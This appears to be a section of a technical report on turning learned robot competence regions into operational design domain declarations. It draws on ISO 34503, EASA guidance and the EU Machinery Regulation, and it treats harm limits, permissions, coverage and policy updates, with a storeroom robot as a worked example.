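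### Hidden interactions and missing measurements

A short rule can hide an interaction with a factor it doesn't mention. Suppose 5% of the cups in the storeroom trials are glossy, and reflections make the policy fail with half of them below 500 lux. Under the rule "at least 400 lux and at most 6 cm", these reflections would cause only about one failure in 300 trials. A customer with only glossy cups and lighting of 450 lux would see the robot fail half the time.

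A tree can also miss interactions between the factors it considers. Suppose a lamp and a cup can each be on the left or right, and the arm's shadow makes the policy fail whenever they are on opposite sides. If all four combinations are equally common, the policy succeeds half the time for either lamp position and half the time for either cup position. Neither position alone helps predict failure, so a tree that adds a question only if it improves the predictions may never include the two questions that together would separate successes from failures perfectly. A table of success rates for pairs of factors would show the pattern.

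Even a correct rule helps a robot only if the robot can measure the quantities in it. A camera that adjusts its exposure automatically can produce equally bright images at 300 and 600 lux, so the robot may need a separate light sensor. It also has to estimate the cup's offset, probably from the same camera. If the estimate can be wrong by 1 cm, the robot should accept only estimates up to 5 cm to be sure that the true offset is at most 6 cm. It might then read a true offset of 4.5 cm as 5.5 cm and reject the cup, so it is certain to accept only true offsets of up to 4 cm. With a minimum of 400 lux, this reduces the share of the competence region that the robot is certain to accept from 53% to 36%.

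Some factors are hard for a robot to measure but easy for a person to check, such as whether the cups are glossy or when someone last replaced the gripper pads. Engineers can keep these in the written rule and assign a person to check them, while the robot checks light and offset during operation. If neither the person nor the robot can check a factor, such as an invisible film of grease on a cup, engineers can still include it in the trials at realistic rates, but they have to accept that the measured success rate depends on how often it occurs. If they can retrain the policy, they can also try to make it less sensitive to that factor.

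## What would an assessor need before accepting a learned region as an operating-domain declaration?

An assessor would need the trial evidence behind a learned region, and also information that trials can't supply, such as where the robot is allowed to work and what it does when conditions change. The assessor might be a safety engineer, an insurer or a certification body, and usually won't have helped train the policy. Car and aircraft standards and machinery law already call for much of this information.

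### What an ODD is for

ISO 34503 (International Organization for Standardization, 2023) sets out how to describe the operational design domain (ODD) of an automated road vehicle. Defining the ODD is the first step in establishing what the vehicle can do, and it informs users, insurers and regulators of the vehicle's limits.

The standard distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain (the conditions in which someone wants to use the vehicle) and the current operational domain (the conditions around it now). Suppose a driverless shuttle's ODD allows up to 5 mm of rain an hour, but the city that wants to buy it sometimes gets 20 mm. On a dry day the shuttle is inside its ODD, but the city still needs a plan for heavy rain.

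ISO expects such gaps because no ODD definition can cover everything that happens on a real road. It therefore calls for an objective boundary, and for a fallback manoeuvre whenever the vehicle leaves its ODD. Testers should also run scenarios outside the ODD and check how much of the ODD their scenarios cover.

A learned region C is a further set, the conditions in which the policy succeeds often enough. If T is the target domain and D is the ODD, an assessor would like to see

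T ⊆ D ⊆ C.

The designers then promise only what the policy can do, and that covers everything the customer needs. In practice T often extends beyond D, and the declaration has to specify what happens in the part of T outside D.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies its definition of the ODD to each component that uses machine learning, as well as to the whole system. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) shows how this could work, and contributes to guidance from a joint industry committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies.

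In their example, a component that helps with take-off has to work at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Too few recorded take-offs begin below sea level to train a model, so the learned model inside the component has a smaller domain that starts at 0 feet. The component must still work between −1,300 and 0 feet without the model.

Kaakai and colleagues also distinguish the specified domain from the domain in which the system actually operates. A specification with a limit of Mach 0.4 would exclude heavy cargo aircraft, which often exceed that speed during take-off. If nobody meant to exclude them, the specification is wrong, and the designers may find out only in service. A missing factor can cause a similar surprise, as the glossy cups did in the storeroom example.

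### What the machinery rules ask for

Robots sold as machinery in Europe will fall under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), from 20 January 2027. The regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires the manufacturer to determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, before estimating the risks. Intended use is use that follows the instructions, and foreseeable misuse is a departure from them that results from predictable human behaviour, such as a worker switching off half the storeroom lights while the robot is still working.

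Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer must set the limits of every safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may make changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, even during learning.

These provisions on limits, control systems and instructions mention neither an ODD nor a learned region. A manufacturer could use trial results to help set the limits, but the regulation gives no method for doing so and no target success rate. More detailed standards cover industrial robots (ISO 10218:2025) and personal care robots (ISO 13482), and both are also based on a risk assessment by the designer.

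The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation but did not change the January 2027 date. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. It requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment contains nothing about learned regions either, though the later requirements could.

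It also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as its provider defines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Automation, convenience and better performance don't count. A failure detector meant only to reduce the number of dropped cups therefore has no safety function, while one meant to stop the arm before it hits somebody does, even if both use the same network.

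A UK government memorandum in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) says that AI can also count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people. In the memorandum, the government expects few current machines to meet the threshold for high-risk AI. An assessor should still ask whether anyone will rely on the region for protection, because a detector sold as a convenience may become the only safeguard against the arm injuring someone.

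### Task success is not safety

A trial can count as a success even if the robot endangered someone. Suppose a robot completes all 300 test runs, but in 12 of them its arm passes within 5 cm of a person's hand at full speed. The results support a success rate of at least 99%, although one run in 25 was dangerous. A failure can also be harmless, as when the robot stops and waits.

The best reply is to record harm separately and give it its own limit. Each condition in the region would then have to satisfy

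p_success(x) ≥ 1 − ε and p_harm(x) ≤ η,

where η is usually much smaller than ε. A customer might accept a dropped paper cup in one run out of 20, but not an injury in one run out of 1,000.

Showing with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below one in 1,000, even as an average over the region, takes 2,995 harmless trials. Because people must not get hurt in these trials, testers can't count injuries and have to measure substitutes, such as contact force or the distance between the arm and a dummy hand.

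Engineers should therefore control the worst harms by other means. Under the European Union's machinery rules, the manufacturer first removes hazards or reduces them by design, then adds protection against the rest, and finally informs users about what remains. Using a motor too weak to injure anyone belongs to the first step, and a written domain on its own belongs to the last. A learned region can support a claim that the robot does its job, but it shouldn't replace a guard or a force limit.

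### Competence is not permission

A hospital robot may be able to open the medicine cupboard every time without being allowed to. Permission depends on law, ownership, privacy and the wishes of the people nearby, none of which appear in a success label.

Learning from outcomes can leave out factors that matter when deciding whether a robot should be allowed to act. Suppose a robot lifts a pan of hot water equally well whether or not a child is in the kitchen. A decision tree trained on success will never split on the child's presence, because it doesn't help predict success. The learned rule will then allow the robot to carry the pan past the child.

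The remedy is to keep a separate set P of permitted conditions, written by people, and to let the robot work only in

D ∩ P.

New trials may justify a larger D, but they should never change P. If retraining teaches the hospital robot to open a new kind of lock, the list of cupboards it may open stays the same. Engineers can judge whether trials support D, but the hospital should decide on P.

### A detector has limits too

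If a learned detector decides whether the robot is inside its domain, the assessor has to know the conditions in which the detector works. Christensen and colleagues left neural-network detectors out of their comparison because each would need its own training, evidence and operational design domain (ODD). The concern is realistic, since camera shake made Mahato and Ren's detector much less accurate.

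A second detector that checks the first would need checking too. The chain can end with a check that needs no learning, such as a light meter, a test image that shows whether the camera has moved, or a comparison of software versions. The detector's domain can then be a short list of measured conditions, and the robot stops or calls a person whenever one of them isn't met. Aviation's nested domains follow the same pattern, since the component that contains a learned model has to deal with conditions the model can't handle.

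Counting failures among runs without an alarm tests the policy and detector together, but the result applies only to the conditions of those trials. An assessor therefore still needs the outer list of conditions, which can't be complete. For example, both the list and the trials will omit steam on the lens if nobody thinks of it.

### A region can flatter a weak policy

A learned region can be accurate even if the robot works only with white cups at noon. Its maker could draw the boundary around those conditions, report a 99% success rate and describe failures elsewhere as use outside the domain. New trials inside the boundary would confirm the figure.

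To prevent this, the customer and the maker should agree on the target domain before testing, and the maker should report how much of it the region covers. If w(x) describes how often each condition occurs in the customer's storeroom, the coverage is

∫_D w(x) dx.

In the storeroom example, the rule "at least 400 lux and at most 6 cm" allows 30% of the tested range of light levels and offsets. People will therefore have to handle most of the cups, unless most cups in actual use stand under bright light and close to their usual place. A reader who saw only the success rate would miss this and think the robot was nearly finished.

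Narrowing a domain after seeing the results is sometimes the honest choice. Kaakai and colleagues excluded low altitudes from their model's domain because the data were missing, and hiding that gap would have been worse. The declaration should still list the excluded conditions and name who or what takes over in each. If a person always has to take over, the customer can work out the cost and may decide not to buy the robot.

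### What the declaration must record

The table below shows a declaration for an imaginary storeroom robot. Shakeri separates an ODD, which may contain infinitely many conditions, from its specification, which is a finite list of statements. Most of the table's entries are included because an assessor can't tell from that list alone how far to trust it.

| Entry | Storeroom robot |
|---|---|
| System | Policy 3.2, with a checksum of its weights; part numbers for the arm, camera and gripper pads |
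| Target domain | Empty cups, 0 to 1,000 lux, offsets up to 12 cm |
| Permission | Aisles 1 to 4, only when the gate is closed |
| Success | Cup upright on the shelf within 30 seconds |
| Harm | Any contact with a person, or contact with anything above the force limit |
| Factors and sensors | Light in lux, from a meter beside the shelf; offset in cm, from the camera, accurate to within 1 cm |
| Rule | At least 400 lux and an estimated offset of at most 5 cm |
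| Test distribution | Light from 400 to 1,000 lux and true offsets from 0 to 6 cm, drawn evenly; 5% glossy cups; nobody within reach |
| Results | 299 successes in 300 runs, so at least 98.4% at 95% confidence; no harmful contact |
| Coverage | 20% to 30% of the target domain, if all its conditions are equally common |
| Known exclusions | Full cups, which nobody tested; cups stacked inside each other, which the robot drops |
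| Response on exit | Before a run, call the attendant; during a run, lower the cup onto a clear surface and stop |
| Events that void it | New weights, a moved camera, different gripper pads, any injury, or five failures in a block of 100 runs |

The trials went up to 6 cm, but the rule stops at 5 cm because the camera can be off by up to 1 cm. The coverage is a range for the same reason.

A new customer can use the test distribution to check whether the 98.4% applies to them. Someone who owns only glossy cups can see that just 5% of the test cups were glossy and ask for more trials. The same entry shows that "no harmful contact" is weak evidence. Three hundred harmless runs support only an upper bound of about 1% on the harm rate. Nobody was within reach during those runs, so they can't show how the robot behaves around people, and the closed gate has to keep people safe.

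If the robot leaves the domain in the middle of a run, cutting the power may make the gripper drop the cup, and the European Union's machinery rules require control systems to prevent held objects from falling. Lowering the cup may also be risky if the lights have failed, so the exit response needs its own trials. Engineers could switch off the lights at random moments and count how often the cup ends up safely on a surface.

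The limit of five failures in 100 runs makes the declaration testable in daily use. If the true success rate were 98.4%, five or more failures would occur in 100 runs only about 2% of the time. Reaching the limit would therefore suggest that the policy has got worse or that the storeroom differs from the trials. The robot should also log the light and offset of every run, so that an assessor can compare the actual operating conditions with the specified domain.

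Some of these records overlap with legal duties. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation. Logs of later versions of safety software must stay available for five years after each upload, and for self-evolving machines, records of decisions by software-based safety systems must be kept for one year. These duties cover safety software, so they may not apply to a policy that only picks up cups. The declaration should therefore require the same records for the policy itself.

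### Approving an update

The machinery rules' term for major changes, "substantial modification", would not cover most retraining. It covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable and strong. A planned monthly update doesn't qualify, even if it moves the boundary of the competence region.

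The declaration therefore needs a stricter rule that any change to the policy's weights suspends it. The new version can keep the old target domain, permissions, definitions and test plan, but it needs new trial results. A changed camera or gripper should also suspend the declaration unless the trials included that change.

Frequent updates also make a lucky pass more likely, just as testing many candidate regions does. If a company submits 20 versions, each with a success rate just below 95%, the chance that at least one completes 59 clean trials is about 63%. The same correction applies, so each version would need 117 clean trials. The declaration should therefore list the rejected versions as well as the accepted one.

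### A fixed rule or a learned boundary

An assessor could approve a fixed rule and use the learned region only as evidence for it, or approve a learned monitor and let the robot work wherever the monitor raises no alarm.

The monitor would usually allow more work than a fixed rule. Suppose 1,000 cups, none of them glossy, are spread evenly over the light levels and offsets in the storeroom example. The policy can reliably handle about 562 of them. A rule requiring at least 400 lux and an offset of at most 6 cm, with perfect measurements, would accept 300 and cause no failures. A monitor that accepts 90% of the cups inside the competence region and 5% of those outside would accept 506 from inside and 22 from outside. The robot would attempt 228 more cups, with up to 22 failures. The extra work may justify that many failures with paper cups, but not with glass bottles of acid.

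A monitor that reads camera images might also catch problems that no one wrote down, such as glare from a glossy cup. But an assessor can't look through its parameters and notice that it doesn't account for something important. With the written rule, the assessor can see at once that there is no limit on the cup's weight and ask why.

A learned monitor may also face a different legal route from a simpler device. The Machinery Regulation lists safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour among the products with the strictest assessment procedures. According to the UK memorandum, these always need third-party assessment. A light meter connected to a simple cut-off could instead count as an ordinary logic unit, which the manufacturer can assess alone if it follows a suitable harmonised standard. The regulation's main list of definitions doesn't define "self-evolving",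 so it is unclear whether a monitor frozen before sale would fall into the stricter group. A monitor that has a safety function and keeps learning after sale almost certainly would, and each change to its boundary might need new approval.

The fixed rule is the better outer boundary for unsupervised work near people. Engineers can still run a frozen monitor inside that boundary, provided it can stop the robot but never extend the domain. Letting the monitor set the boundary makes more sense where a failure has minor consequences, a person can easily correct it, and the customer has agreed in advance how many failures to accept.
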